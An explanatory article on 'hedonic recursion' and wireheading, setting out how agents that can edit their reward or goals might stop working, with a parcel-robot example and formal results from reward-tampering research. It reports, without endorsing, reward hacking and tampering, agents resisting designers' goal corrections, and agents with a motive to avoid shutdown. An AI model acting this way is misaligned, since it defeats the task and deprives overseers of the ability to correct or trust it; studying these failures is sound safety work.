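# Hedonic recursion: what happens to motivation when an agent controls its own reward

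## What is hedonic recursion, and where does the idea come from?

Hedonic recursion is one way an agent that can alter itself might fail. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses what to do based on what it observes, including animals, people and computer programs. Agents usually have an internal signal of success that steers what they do next. An agent that can control this signal can switch it on for a trivial act, or for no act at all. Its reward then no longer depends on what it achieves and no longer guides its behaviour. The name comes from an obscure 2013 blog post, but the concern is at least a generation older.

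Suppose a warehouse robot sorts parcels. Each time a parcel lands in the right bin, a counter goes up by one, and the robot's learning program adjusts itself to make the counter rise faster. On a good day the counter reaches 4,000. If the program becomes capable enough to model its own workings, it could find where the counter is stored in memory and write 4,000 there directly. It could also leave the counter alone and change the rule that updates it, so that one twitch of the gripper adds 4,000. In either case, the robot gets a full day's reward without sorting anything, so the reward no longer gives it a reason to pick up a parcel.

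### Reward, policy and utility function

Reward is a number, or in animals a brain signal, that indicates how well things are going and strengthens the behaviour that came just before it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds agents around such a signal. The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent takes both into account in choosing its next action. The rule by which it chooses is its policy. If h is the history of everything that has happened so far, the policy π gives the next action as

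a = π(h)

and learning means changing π so that the total reward, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, comes out higher. Nothing in that sum refers to parcels. The designer cares about parcels and has arranged for them to produce reward, but the learning procedure works on the numbers alone.

A utility function is a rule an agent uses to score possible outcomes or whole histories of events. The agent receives a reward after the fact, but it can apply a utility function to outcomes it has only predicted, including some it will never perceive. For example, "the parcel reaches its address" can score high even if the agent never learns of the delivery. If the utility of a history is defined as the sum of the rewards in it, utility and total reward are the same. With other utility functions they differ, and an agent that scores deliveries may have no motive to tamper with a counter.

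Self-modification means that an agent changes its own program or memory or, in the case of an animal, its own nervous system. The usual model of reinforcement learning doesn't allow for this. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau, a French AI theorist, called that model dualist because it puts the process that chooses actions outside the world those actions affect. A real program runs on a computer that is part of the world, so its actions can in principle change the program itself. Orseau remarked that source code is even easier to tamper with than a human brain. He still thought the usual model was safe enough to use when one can assume that the agent's internals can't be altered, as if a person had an unbreakable skull that no drug or magnetic field could ever get through, but hedonic recursion becomes possible when that assumption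 fails.

### The blog post of 2013

In 2011, Orseau and his colleague Mark Ring showed that some kinds of theoretical agent will maximise their reward by taking direct control of their own inputs. When Muehlhauser asked him about this result, Orseau explained that an agent can easily fake a reward but cannot fake new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it might plant for itself to find.

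Three days after the interview, the blog "Consciousness and how it got to be that way" published a response, *A Possible Solution to Hedonic Recursion in Self-Modifying Agents* (2013). Most of it is about whether Orseau's contrast between reward and knowledge could solve the problem. The blogger gives no name, either there or in the other posts from that spring, such as *A Problem With Detecting Wild Complexity* (2013). The blogger introduces the term with "This is called hedonic recursion", as if it were already in use. The term seems to be very rare, and most people who write about the problem use other words.

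The blogger starts from a system that can modify its own goals. This lets the system find and reconcile goals that conflict. The danger is that an agent able to "get under its own hood" can "constantly reward itself for nothing, breaking the feedback loop entirely". In that loop, behaviour affects the world, those effects produce reward, and the reward shapes behaviour. The blogger does not explain the word "recursion", but it presumably refers to the reward system running on its own output.

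The post gives a milder example, in which a person wants to be healthy but also loves chocolate. With access to their own hardware, they could settle the conflict either by making chocolate less enjoyable or by ceasing to mind being ill. The blogger thinks the first option is obviously better for long-term survival, but points out that someone who picks the second will not care afterwards. That is true, but the person still cares a good deal when making the choice. The blogger does not discuss whether to judge the options from the standpoint before the change or the one after it.

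The blogger thinks even the bad solution to the chocolate problem is far less dangerous than "getting a shot of dopamine for doing nothing" (dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain's reward circuits). The blogger adds that, for any goal-seeking agent with the power to do this, the option "will very quickly be realized". "Realized" could mean only that the agent will notice the option, which is plausible for a clever agent. If it means that the agent will take the option, the claim needs an argument, and the blogger offers little beyond the well-known experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains and neglected everything else.

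The blogger argues that life on Earth has not already collapsed in this way because animals cannot modify themselves. Their neurons fix what causes pleasure and pain, and an animal can get rewards only through behaviour that changes something outside itself. The rewards are still internal. If a bright light hurts someone's eyes, the blogger observes, the pain is in the experience and not in the light. Acting on the outside world is just the usual way to produce a state inside the animal, and a more direct way would work as well.

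Some animals have found more direct ways to get pleasure. The blogger lists elephants that remember where to find fermented fruit, elephant seals that dive needlessly deep and bring on narcosis, primates that masturbate, and humans who take heroin. The evidence is thin, because the post cites no source for the elephants and qualifies the claim about seals with "we think". The examples also don't fit the explanation well, because all these animals still get their reward through behaviour. The elephant has to walk to the tree, and the heroin user has to find the money. The need to act for reward therefore cannot by itself be what has kept living things safe. A better version of the claim would be that most behaviour that brings pleasure also helps an animal survive or reproduce, and that the exceptions take effort. An agent with full access to itself could reduce that effort to almost nothing.

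### Minsky's version

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had made the central argument twenty-seven years earlier, on a single page of *The Society of Mind* (Minsky, 1986). The book describes the mind as many small processes, each mindless by itself. Under the heading "Self-knowledge is dangerous", Minsky grants that a mind that wants to change itself would benefit from knowing how it works, but he thinks the same knowledge might as easily help it wreck itself. People already take up almost anything that promises to alter them, he writes, including drugs, meditation, music and even conversation.

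Minsky sees pleasure as part of the machinery of learning, and part of its role is to restrain us. People get bored of repeating an activity, even one they liked at first, because without variety the pleasure systems "tend to satiate". He thinks every learning machine must have some such protection, since otherwise it could get stuck in one activity forever. He adds that we are lucky that these mechanisms are hard to suppress.

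Boredom protects only someone who cannot switch it off. A person with full control of their pleasure systems could remove satiation too, and have, in Minsky's words, "the pleasure of success without the need for any actual accomplishment". He concludes that this would be "the end of everything".

Minsky does not argue further for that conclusion, and spends the rest of the page on what stops people from reaching it. One obstacle is that we find it hard to tell what is happening inside our own minds. Two pages earlier, he argued that even a complete view of the brain's signals would not help anyone who lacked a theory to interpret them. The other obstacle is that the processes people might most want to change, those that shaped their ideals in infancy, are especially hard to change. Minsky regards this difficulty as a safeguard. People can reverse an ordinary change of mind if it turns out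 badly, because they still judge the result by the same ideals, but after a change to the ideals themselves, "nothing is left to turn you back".

In the blogger's chocolate example, the altered person will not mind the change. Minsky goes further, pointing out that for the same reason the person will not undo it. But both of Minsky's obstacles are facts about human brains. A machine might be able to read and edit its own code, and its designers might never have given it ideals that resist revision.

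A few pages earlier, Minsky describes something similar that he thinks may already happen by accident. Some people come out of a period of mental stress feeling that everything has been revealed to them and every question answered, yet they cannot recount any details. He suspects that the stress suppressed their ability to doubt, so they remember that no question went unanswered but forget that they asked none. If he is right, they felt that they understood without understanding anything. He gives no case histories to support this.

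The idea also appeared in speculation about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. *Authenticity and the Fermi paradox*, a 2010 blog post, suggests that intelligent beings who can rewire themselves might retreat into virtual worlds of their own, then reprogram their goals until there is no chance they will ever want to leave. This applies Minsky's point about ideals to a whole species.

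### Cheating the measure, the signal or the standard

The most common term in this area is "wireheading". Larry Niven coined it in a science fiction story to describe people who run current through a wire into the brain's pleasure centre. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Organlegging* entry dates the story to January 1969. Writers on AI adopted the word for machines that interfere with their own reward. Wireheading is easy to confuse with two related ideas, and the parcel robot helps to distinguish them.

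Reward hacking is the broad term for getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend. In the most familiar cases, the agent exploits a bad measure. For example, the robot might discover that it can earn reward by lifting a parcel out of the right bin and dropping it back in, 4,000 times a day. The counter works properly and the rule is exactly as the designer wrote it, but it rewards parcels landing in bins when the designer wanted parcels sorted. The reward still guides the robot's behaviour effectively, but towards a useless task.

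Wireheading means raising the reward signal by acting on the signal itself instead of on what it was meant to measure. The robot that writes 4,000 into the counter is wireheading. A parcel in the right bin is still supposed to earn a point, but the number in the counter no longer depends on that rule. Wireheading is also a form of reward hacking in the broad sense, because the agent gets high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

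In utility self-modification, the agent changes its utility function so that outcomes that used to score low now score high. Suppose the robot scores outcomes by how many parcels it has sorted, and rewrites that standard so that a twitch of the gripper is worth as much as a full day's sorting. Its score is accurate by the new standard, which makes the change harder for the robot to detect. The person who stops minding illness has also changed how they value an outcome.

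Authors draw these lines in different places. Muehlhauser uses "wirehead" narrowly, for agents that take control of their own input stimuli. The wireheading entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, also records a much wider sense, which covers any method of producing "counterfeit utility" by pursuing a good feeling directly and missing what we value. Behind the loose usage is a real difficulty, which is that the same edit can count as wireheading in one agent and as utility self-modification in another, depending on what the agent was maximising beforehand. If an agent's utility is the sum of its rewards, rewriting the rule that assigns those rewards doesn't change its utility function. The agent still scores histories by total reward and has only found an indirect way to raise the signal.

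Hedonic recursion covers both wireheading and utility self-modification, provided that the agent ends up getting reward without having to do anything for it. An agent can reach that state by giving itself a goal that any action satisfies, although the blogger applies the name to short-circuiting reward directly and treats goal-rewriting as a lesser danger. Many changes to one's own goals don't count. For example, a person who makes chocolate less tempting has changed what they enjoy but still has to look after their health. The term also excludes exploiting a bad measure, because a robot that drops the same parcel all day to earn points is still working for them.

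The same distinction applies to the blogger's animals. Heroin acts directly on the reward circuits, so the user comes close to wireheading. Masturbation looks more like exploiting a bad measure, because the senses and the reward system are responding normally to a stimulus that usually accompanied mating in the evolutionary past.

As a claim about motivation, the argument applies to any agent that can control the signal that steers its behaviour. The word "hedonic" can mislead because it suggests that the agent must feel pleasure, but the parcel robot need not feel anything. Even in brains, reward may be distinct from pleasure. The LessWrong entry mentions some evidence for this, so a person with a wire in the head might feel driven to continue without being happy.

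## How does the argument run, and what does it assume?

The blogger of 2013 expected any goal-seeking agent with access to its own reward to use that access very quickly. Access alone is not enough for this to follow. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The agent chooses by the reward it expects to receive, not by what the reward stands for.
2. It can set its own reward, or the standard by which it earns reward.
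3. It knows that it can.
4. Reward that it gives itself costs nothing and does not fade with repetition.
5. Nothing else drives it.

If all five hold, the agent will reward itself for some trivial act or for nothing at all, and its reward will give it no reason to do anything else.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) give a shorter list. They expect an agent to manipulate its reward if its actions can influence how the reward is measured, if it can keep doing so over repeated rounds, and if the manipulated reward stays above the reward for honest work. These conditions correspond roughly to premises 2 and 4. The other three premises are built into their mathematical model, in which the agent pursues only the reward it observes and follows the best possible policy, which presupposes that it knows what each action will bring.

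### A robot that blinks

Suppose the parcel robot runs forever, one step at a time, and that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size, a reward two steps away for 0.81, and so on. The value of a course of action is then

V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If the reward is r at every step, this adds up to r/(1 − γ), which here is 10r. Suppose sorting parcels gives a reward of 0.6 per step and idling gives 0.2. Sorting is then worth 6 and idling 2, so the robot sorts. Blinking its status light is one way of idling, so it is also worth 2.

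Now the robot rewrites the rule so that a blink gives a reward of 1, the most its counter can record in a step. Blinking forever is worth 10, while sorting forever is still worth 6. Sorting for even one step before returning to blinking lowers the total to 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6. That loss of 0.4 is the same for any discount factor. Africa and Ting prove that, in general, the best policy is for the agent to give itself the maximum reward at every step.

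The robot could instead rewrite the rule so that everything pays 1. Then every act is worth 10.

| What the robot does forever | Original rewards | Blinking pays 1 | Everything pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts parcels | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Idles | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Blinks | 2 | 10 | 10 |

Both edits fit the description of hedonic recursion, but they affect the robot's motivation differently. If only blinking gives a reward of 1, the robot has lost its reason to sort parcels and gained a stronger reason to blink. It now has a single, trivial goal, which gives it a motive to replace the bulb when it burns out. If everything gives a reward of 1, the robot has no preferences left, so replacing the bulb is worth as much as leaving it burned out.

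A robot with no preferences may still act. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which is about working out an agent's rewards from its behavior, points out that an agent with the same reward everywhere may behave in any way, including as an agent with real goals would. The robot could keep sorting parcels, and an observer could not tell that it no longer had any reason to.

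Both edits are worth 10, so the argument does not determine which one the robot would make. A cautious robot might prefer to make everything give a reward of 1, because then a broken light could not reduce its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) notes in passing that an agent has nothing to gain from tampering if every state already gives the maximum reward. After its edit, the robot would also have nothing to gain from undoing the change, so it would be as unable to turn back as Minsky's person with altered ideals.

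### Why the conclusion needs all five premises

A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises what Everitt and colleagues call the observed reward, the one it actually receives, and not the intended reward, which would encourage the designer's task. If the robot instead chose by the number of parcels it expected to sort, it would have no reason to choose the blinking edit, because it would then sort nothing.

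Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that training the robot with rewards alone can't guarantee that it will care about parcels instead. If a high reward has always followed a well-sorted parcel, the robot's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: that the parcels matter, or that the arrival of the reward does. No observation can rule out the second. They conclude that an agent may settle on it. Which hypothesis a given agent favours presumably depends on what it assumed at the start. So an agent can come to satisfy the first premise without anyone having designed it to.

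Hedonic recursion requires an agent with enough control to get a high reward without working for it, so the second premise has to mean more than some influence over the reward. Everitt and colleagues describe a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, so each diamond should add 1 to the reward and each rock should subtract 1. But these two weights are also switches on the grid, and the agent can flip either of them between −1 and +1 by standing on it. A standard agent does best by setting both weights to +1 and then collecting rocks as well as diamonds. This agent has tampered with its own standard, but it still has to keep moving objects, because its reward depends on how many it moves.

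An agent that never discovers that it controls its reward will keep behaving as before. The parcel robot might have a writable counter for years and keep sorting, because it expects 6 from sorting and doesn't know it could get 10. But an agent may not need much understanding to discover its control. A learning program that blinked once by accident and got a high reward would become more likely to blink again. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether an agent needs advanced causal reasoning to exploit its reward, and remark that competence often comes before comprehension.

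The premise about fading matters a lot in the example. Suppose each blink gives only 0.9 times as much reward as the one before. Blinking forever is then worth about 5.3, which is less than sorting. The robot does best to blink five times, after which the next blink would give less than 0.6, and then sort parcels for good, which is worth about 7 in all. If the reward for blinking recovered while the robot worked, the robot would take regular breaks to blink but still do most of its job.

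People's pleasures do fade. *Subjective functions* (2025) cites evidence that a food becomes less pleasant as someone keeps eating it, and that lottery winners are not generally happier than other people. But fading protects an agent only if the alternatives keep their value, and the lottery winners also took less pleasure in mundane events. If a big reward dulls the small ones too, work may lose its appeal along with the self-given reward, and blinking may still be more rewarding than work. The same paper mentions that people who become desensitised to a drug may take more of it to compensate. An agent with full access to its pleasure systems could also switch the fading off, as Minsky saw.

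Penalties work in a similar way. If every blink reduced the robot's reward by more than 0.4, it would stay at work. A one-off penalty is weaker protection. If the edit took five steps, during which the robot earned nothing, it would be worth 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9, and the robot would keep working. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the robot would accept up to fifty steps without reward. Patience is usually a good trait in an agent, but here it makes the agent more willing to give up reward now for access to its own reward later.

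The last premise excludes motives that do not depend on reward. Suppose the robot also has an urge to sort parcels that it cannot edit, and that this urge counts as much as an extra reward of 0.5 per step. Sorting then totals 11 and beats blinking, which totals 10. If the urge were worth less than 0.4 per step, blinking would win. But if every action earns a reward of 1, the rewards cancel out and even the faintest urge to sort is enough to make the robot sort. An agent that gives itself the same reward for everything is therefore the most easily swayed by its other motives. Such an agent would have no reason to do anything only if it had no other motives at all.

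It can be hard to tell which premise a real refusal violates. Davies (2008), in the blog post *Controlling Pleasure*, imagines a button on the chest that gives its owner a surge of pleasure with each press. He thinks someone who had one might press it all day, but he would turn it down because "It does not jibe with my values". Davies also thinks that, at the level of the brain, people probably do everything they decide to do because they expect a reward. If so, his refusal comes from reward too, even though he cites his values, because the thought of a life spent pressing a button appeals to him less than the thought of a productive one. He judges the future by how he feels about it now rather than by how much pleasure he would feel later, so the first premise fails. By contrast, a hedonistic agent in the formal sense, which values each future moment by the utility function it will have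 then, would provably choose to make its goals trivial.

### Why a high level of reward does no harm

It is tempting to explain the loss of motivation by satisfaction, as if a robot that already has 10 could not be bothered with work worth 6. The arithmetic points elsewhere. Go back to the original rewards and add 0.3 to all of them. Sorting now pays 0.9 a step and is worth 9, while idling pays 0.5 and is worth 5. The robot gets more whatever it does, but the gap is still 4 and it still sorts. With 0.4 added, a sorting robot gets 1 at every step, worth 10, which is exactly what the blinking robot gets. It keeps sorting all the same, because idling would bring it only 6. (Proposals to make life permanently pleasant but still varied rely on this.)

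The general rule covers what mathematicians call positive affine changes: multiply every reward by a positive number a, then add a constant b. The value of any course of action changes from V to

aV + b/(1 − γ)

The second term is the same for every course of action, so it does not affect how the agent ranks them. Multiplying by a positive number does not change the ranking either. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) gives a short proof that such changes do not alter the best policy. For instance, halving all the rewards gives 3 against 1, and the robot still sorts.

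The rule fails when a is zero. Giving a reward of 1 for everything is the same as multiplying all the original rewards by 0 and adding 1. Multiplying by 0 removes the differences between the rewards. The added constant only sets the reward level, so the robot would be just as aimless if it gave itself 0 for everything.

In practice, raising every reward can still erase the differences between them, because most signals have a maximum. If the robot's counter can record at most 1 per step, adding 0.8 to every reward brings both sorting and idling to 1, so they no longer differ. Neurons also have a maximum firing rate. An agent that turns its reward up as far as it will go may therefore lose these differences without meaning to.

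The training of language models offers a practical case. In a widely used method of teaching them to reason, the model answers the same problem several times and a program marks each answer 1 or 0. Training then shifts the model towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the strength of this shift depends on how much the marks disagree. If k out of G answers are right, it is proportional to

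√(k(G − k))/G

With eight answers, this is 0.5 if four are right, and 0 if all eight are right or all eight are wrong. The model learns nothing from these unanimous groups. For a large collection of maths problems, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward contributes nothing to the update whenever every answer in the group gets the same number, high or low.

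The claim that the agent has no reason to act is ambiguous. A robot that plans each move afresh has no basis for choosing when all rewards are equal, but one that acts on habits built up by earlier rewards will keep those habits, because equal rewards neither strengthen nor weaken them. The first premise describes the planning robot better than the habitual one.

An agent can even give itself small unearned rewards without harm, as long as they cancel out. Suppose the robot gives every situation a score Φ and adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation) to each reward. Let γ be 0.9, and let standing by the bins score 1 and being anywhere else score 0. Walking up to the bins then brings a bonus of 0.9. Walking away again brings a penalty of 1, which counts for 0.9 because it comes one step later. The robot therefore gains nothing by going back and forth. In the long run, the total of these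 bonuses depends only on where the robot started. A theorem from 1999, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates, shows that bonuses of this form never change which policies are best. Apart from positive affine changes, they are the only changes to reward that are safe in every environment. The bonus for blinking does not have this form, because no later penalty cancels it.

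### When the agent can end the run

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if every course of action collects it equally often, which may not be the case if the agent can end its own run. Suppose a robot earns 3 for sending one last parcel, after which the operator switches it off for good. If it keeps the parcel, it can idle forever, which is worth 2, so it sends the parcel. Now add 0.3 to every reward. Sending the parcel is worth 3.3, because the robot collects the constant only once, while idling forever is worth 5, so the robot keeps the parcel.

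De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, describe how adding a large enough constant makes an agent drag out its task, while subtracting a large enough one makes it finish as fast as possible. They correct for this by treating the end of a run as an endless series of steps with zero reward and applying the constant to those steps too. In the example, the final step should gain 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 instead of 0.3. Sending the parcel is then worth 6 and idling 5, which restores the original gap of 1.

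The same exception applies to the robot that gives itself a reward of 1 whatever it does. If it can affect whether it is running, its acts are no longer all worth 10, and it may still have a motive to stay switched on. This possibility follows from the question of agent mortality in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011).

### Pleasure as an end in itself

In one sense, reward was the agent's only goal from the beginning. The first premise implies that the robot sorted parcels only as a means to reward. The reward was also always inside the agent, just as the pain caused by a bright light is in the person who feels it.

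The edit removes the connection between the reward and the world. Under the original rule, someone who could see only the robot's counter could tell whether it was sorting parcels, because the counter would rise by 0.6 a step if it was and by 0.2 if it was not. After the blinking edit, someone who sees a reward of 1 learns only that the robot has blinked, which is a fact about the robot rather than the world. If the reward is 1 whatever happens, they learn nothing from the counter. Cohen and colleagues describe this as decoupling the reward from its referent, the thing it was meant to indicate.

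Like the observer, the robot loses this information. If someone swapped the labels on the bins overnight, the original robot's reward would fall the next morning, and the robot could learn the new arrangement from its mistakes. After either edit, the reward would stay at 1 while the parcels went to the wrong addresses.

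## Would an agent that can rewrite its goals choose to make them easy?

According to premise 1, the agent chooses by the reward it expects to receive. An agent that cared about something else would have good reason to leave its goals alone. Omohundro (2009) explains why in *AGI-08 Talk*. When an agent changes its own software, the change affects everything it does afterward. A faster algorithm would help it permanently, but even a subtle change of goals could make it behave badly, as judged by its current goals, for the rest of its existence. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist talks it into wanting to burn them. The agent might be content once it had changed, but while it still loves books, it can foresee that it would burn them and has every reason to ignore the arsonist.

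Omohundro therefore expects capable agents to guard their utility functions, with three exceptions. An agent might have an unusual goal about its own utility function, such as keeping the stored function equal to zero for as long as possible. It might delete parts of a very large utility function to save memory, if it expected never to need them. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, and reveal that desire to deter opponents. None of these exceptions involves an agent changing its goals because the new ones are easier to satisfy.

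Protecting a goal helps only if the goal is about the right thing. Omohundro describes a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can take the same shortcut as the parcel robot and change the number directly. A goal of winning games gives it no reason to do that. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, Omohundro expects almost all self-improving systems to protect both their utility functions and the way they measure utility.

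### A model in which every action also picks a goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into mathematics and looked for cases where it fails. In their model, every action has two parts:

action = (move, next utility function)

Each action has two parts. The first is a move that affects the world, and the second sets the utility function that the agent will use to choose its next action. The agent can keep its goals unchanged by picking the function it already has. A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total for any future is at most 10.

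Everitt and colleagues deliberately give the agent more power than a real one would have, letting it make any change to itself at any time. If an agent with unlimited access to itself can be safe, so can one with less. They also don't penalise self-modification. A penalty would be an easy way to stop dangerous changes, but it could also stop useful ones, such as a rewrite that makes the program faster, and it may be hard to write a penalty that stops only the dangerous changes.

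A second version of the model lets the agent choose its next policy directly. Ordinary learning does not count as a change of policy, because a policy is a rule for responding to the whole history, and a fixed rule can respond differently as experience builds up. The two versions give much the same results, except for the hedonistic agents described below.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the model with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3" and receives the new position and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether anyone has just won. Its utility function is the latest reward. The designers want it to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface lets it discover a command that changes its utility function to "return 1". If it used the command, every possible history would get the highest score from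 then on.

### Why the answer depends on how the agent values the future

Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it works out the value of an action. Let u₀ be its utility function now, u₁ the one it picks in this step, u₂ the one it will pick in the next step, and so on. Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the histories up to the end of each of those steps. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have by then:

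u₁(h₁) + γu₂(h₂) + γ²u₃(h₃) + …

An ignorant agent and a realistic agent both judge the whole future by their present utility function:

u₀(h₁) + γu₀(h₂) + γ²u₀(h₃) + …

Each agent averages over the futures it considers possible. The ignorant and realistic agents use the same sum but predict different futures. The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep choosing as it does now even if it modifies itself, while the realistic agent works out how the modification would change its later choices.

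Suppose good chess scores 0.6 a step. Good play forever is then worth 6, like the parcel robot's sorting. If the agent rewrites its utility function so that every move scores 1, it has no reason to look for good moves, and its careless play would score 0.1 a step by the old standard. In the model, the agent can make a good move and make this change in the same step.

The hedonistic agent expects to score 1 at every step from the current one on if it rewrites its goal, so it values rewriting at 10 and does it. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well after the rewrite and judges that play by the old standard, so it values both options at 6. The realistic agent expects to make one more good move and then play carelessly forever. It refuses to rewrite because, by its present standard, that is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, less than the 6 it expects from keeping its goal.

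| Agent | Utility function it judges by | Behaviour it expects after rewriting | Value of not rewriting | Value of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have | Makes no difference to the score | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Good chess | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Careless chess | 6 | 1.5 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each agent. For the hedonistic agent, they prove that no choice is better, by the agent's own estimate, than adopting a utility function that always returns 1 (Theorem 14). This is because no future can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and the change reaches that limit. The theorem holds even if the agent correctly predicts that it will play badly afterward, because it also predicts that its new utility function will still return 1.

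According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent expects the same value whether or not it modifies itself, so it has no motive either to ruin itself or to avoid doing so. The risk is that it will modify itself by accident, as when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer. An ignorant rover might take into account the time it would lose in the collision, but not the bad decisions it would make afterwards.

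By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later gives itself will also act optimally by the original utility function. Suppose the agent is considering a policy that would choose badly after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so it expects less value from this policy than from keeping its current one. An optimal agent would therefore not make the change. The same reasoning applies to every later policy. The agent may still modify itself, but only in ways that do no harm by its original utility function.

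Hibbard had already proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012, Proposition 4): an agent that judges changes by its present utility function will never choose to modify itself. The proof assumes that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. Hibbard finds the second assumption reasonable because there is no point in making the effort to change without a gain. But the result depends heavily on this assumption. As Everitt and colleagues point out, an ignorant agent that followed the same rule would also leave itself alone, because it never expects an improvement. Theorem 16 doesn't need the rule, so a realistic agent can break ties in any way and still be safe.

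### What the safety result leaves out

The chess agent's utility function is its latest reward. If the agent is realistic, it won't replace that function with "return 1", but it might change the chess program to give it a reward of 1 whether or not it wins. It has a strong motive to do this because, by its current utility function, a reward of 1 at every step has a total value of 10. Everitt and colleagues note that Theorem 16 does not cover such a case, and that Ring and Orseau had already modelled agents that falsify their own inputs.

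This is the most important limit for hedonic recursion. The theorem rules out utility self-modification but not wireheading. A realistic agent whose utility function measures reward satisfies premise 1, and it will protect that goal as firmly as Omohundro's book-lover protects hers. It is in the same position as the robot that maximises its register.

The guarantee also covers only the path that the agent actually takes. The chess agent could adopt a policy that plays terribly in positions that arise only from openings it never uses, without expecting to do any worse. If someone else set up one of those positions, the agent might play badly.

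Even when the result works as intended, it makes the agent resist correction. Suppose the designers realise that they should have asked for instructive games instead of wins, and that an agent with this new goal would earn only 0.3 a step by the old standard. To the old agent, accepting the correction is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.3, and refusing it is worth 6, so it will refuse for the same reason that it refused "return 1". Everitt and colleagues also note that a realistic agent that is supposed to learn its goals from people may turn itself into one that has stopped learning. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the utility it expects.

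The theorem also assumes that the agent always finds the best action and knows what each modification will do. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax this assumption. They consider an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by a small amount ε, and calculate how much value it could lose through self-modification by step t. In the worst case, the loss is

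ε/γᵗ⁻¹

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). The formula grows because of discounting. With γ = 0.9, a loss 20 steps away counts for only about an eighth of its size today, so an agent that tolerates a small loss now will tolerate one about eight times as large at that distance. If ε is 0.1, or 1% of the maximum value of 10, the agent could lose everything by step 45. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error that is again 1% of the maximum, this would take about 460 steps.

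Tětek and colleagues find that some mistakes don't grow in this way. If the agent optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, belief about the world or discount factor, the most it can lose stays fixed however long it runs. For example, when γ is 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the utility function leads to a loss of at most 0.2. The agent still refuses any change that looks worse by its own nearly correct standard. The exponential loss is a worst case, which they don't expect every imperfect agent to reach. They also assume that nobody steps in to correct the agent.

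### Drift by small steps

An agent can also end up with easy goals through a series of changes that each looked acceptable. Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* describes how this might happen to people. Most people do not want to reprogram their brains for permanent satisfaction, but someone having a bad day might choose to feel slightly better all the time. The idea of constant bliss might then put them off less, and they might go a little further. A realistic agent would foresee the whole series and might refuse the first change, but someone who looks only one change ahead would not see that reason to refuse.

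The chess agent could drift in a similar way. Suppose it can mix its present standard with "return 1", so that each step scores

(1 − w) × chess score + w

If w is less than 1, this is a positive affine change, so the agent ranks its moves exactly as before and plays just as well. A realistic agent would have no objection to setting w to 0.999, but it would then have very little to gain or lose in chess. Switching to "return 1" would be a loss of 4.5 by the original standard, but only 0.0045 by the new one. A perfect optimiser would still refuse to switch. An agent that overlooks differences smaller than 0.01 would never go straight to "return 1", but it could get there in two steps. It would avoid the first step only if it foresaw that it would overlook the loss in the second.

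*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, argues that permanently fixing an agent's goals to prevent drift makes other problems worse. People's motives change because anything that predicts reward can become rewarding in itself, as money does. Designers could prevent this kind of change in an agent by hard-coding its goal, but the agent's understanding of the world will keep changing as it learns, and the fixed goal may come to mean something else. An agent told to make people happy might treat them kindly at first and later conclude that forcing heroin on them would make them happier.

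Herd and colleagues think the looser human system provides some protection here. A Christian who loses their faith often still believes in helping the poor, because helping has become valuable to them in its own right. But the same looseness leaves people open to wireheading. Herd and colleagues imagine an implant that produces constant ecstasy, switches itself off whenever its owner needs to eat, and has no side effects. A person who judged it only by their existing goals would turn it down, because the implant would stop them from pursuing those goals. But people have found new pleasures rewarding before, so the idea of a new, easy pleasure already appeals to them. Someone could therefore judge the future by present standards, as a realistic agent does, and still choose the implant.

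Herd and colleagues also doubt that an agent could be realistic all the time. It would have to predict the state of the world after each option and then evaluate it, which takes far more computation than relying on what has worked before. People seem to evaluate options this way for only some decisions. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an agent picks its thoughts by habit but fully evaluates major actions, such as changing its own motives. They conclude that preventing such changes seems possible in principle but may be too difficult in practice.

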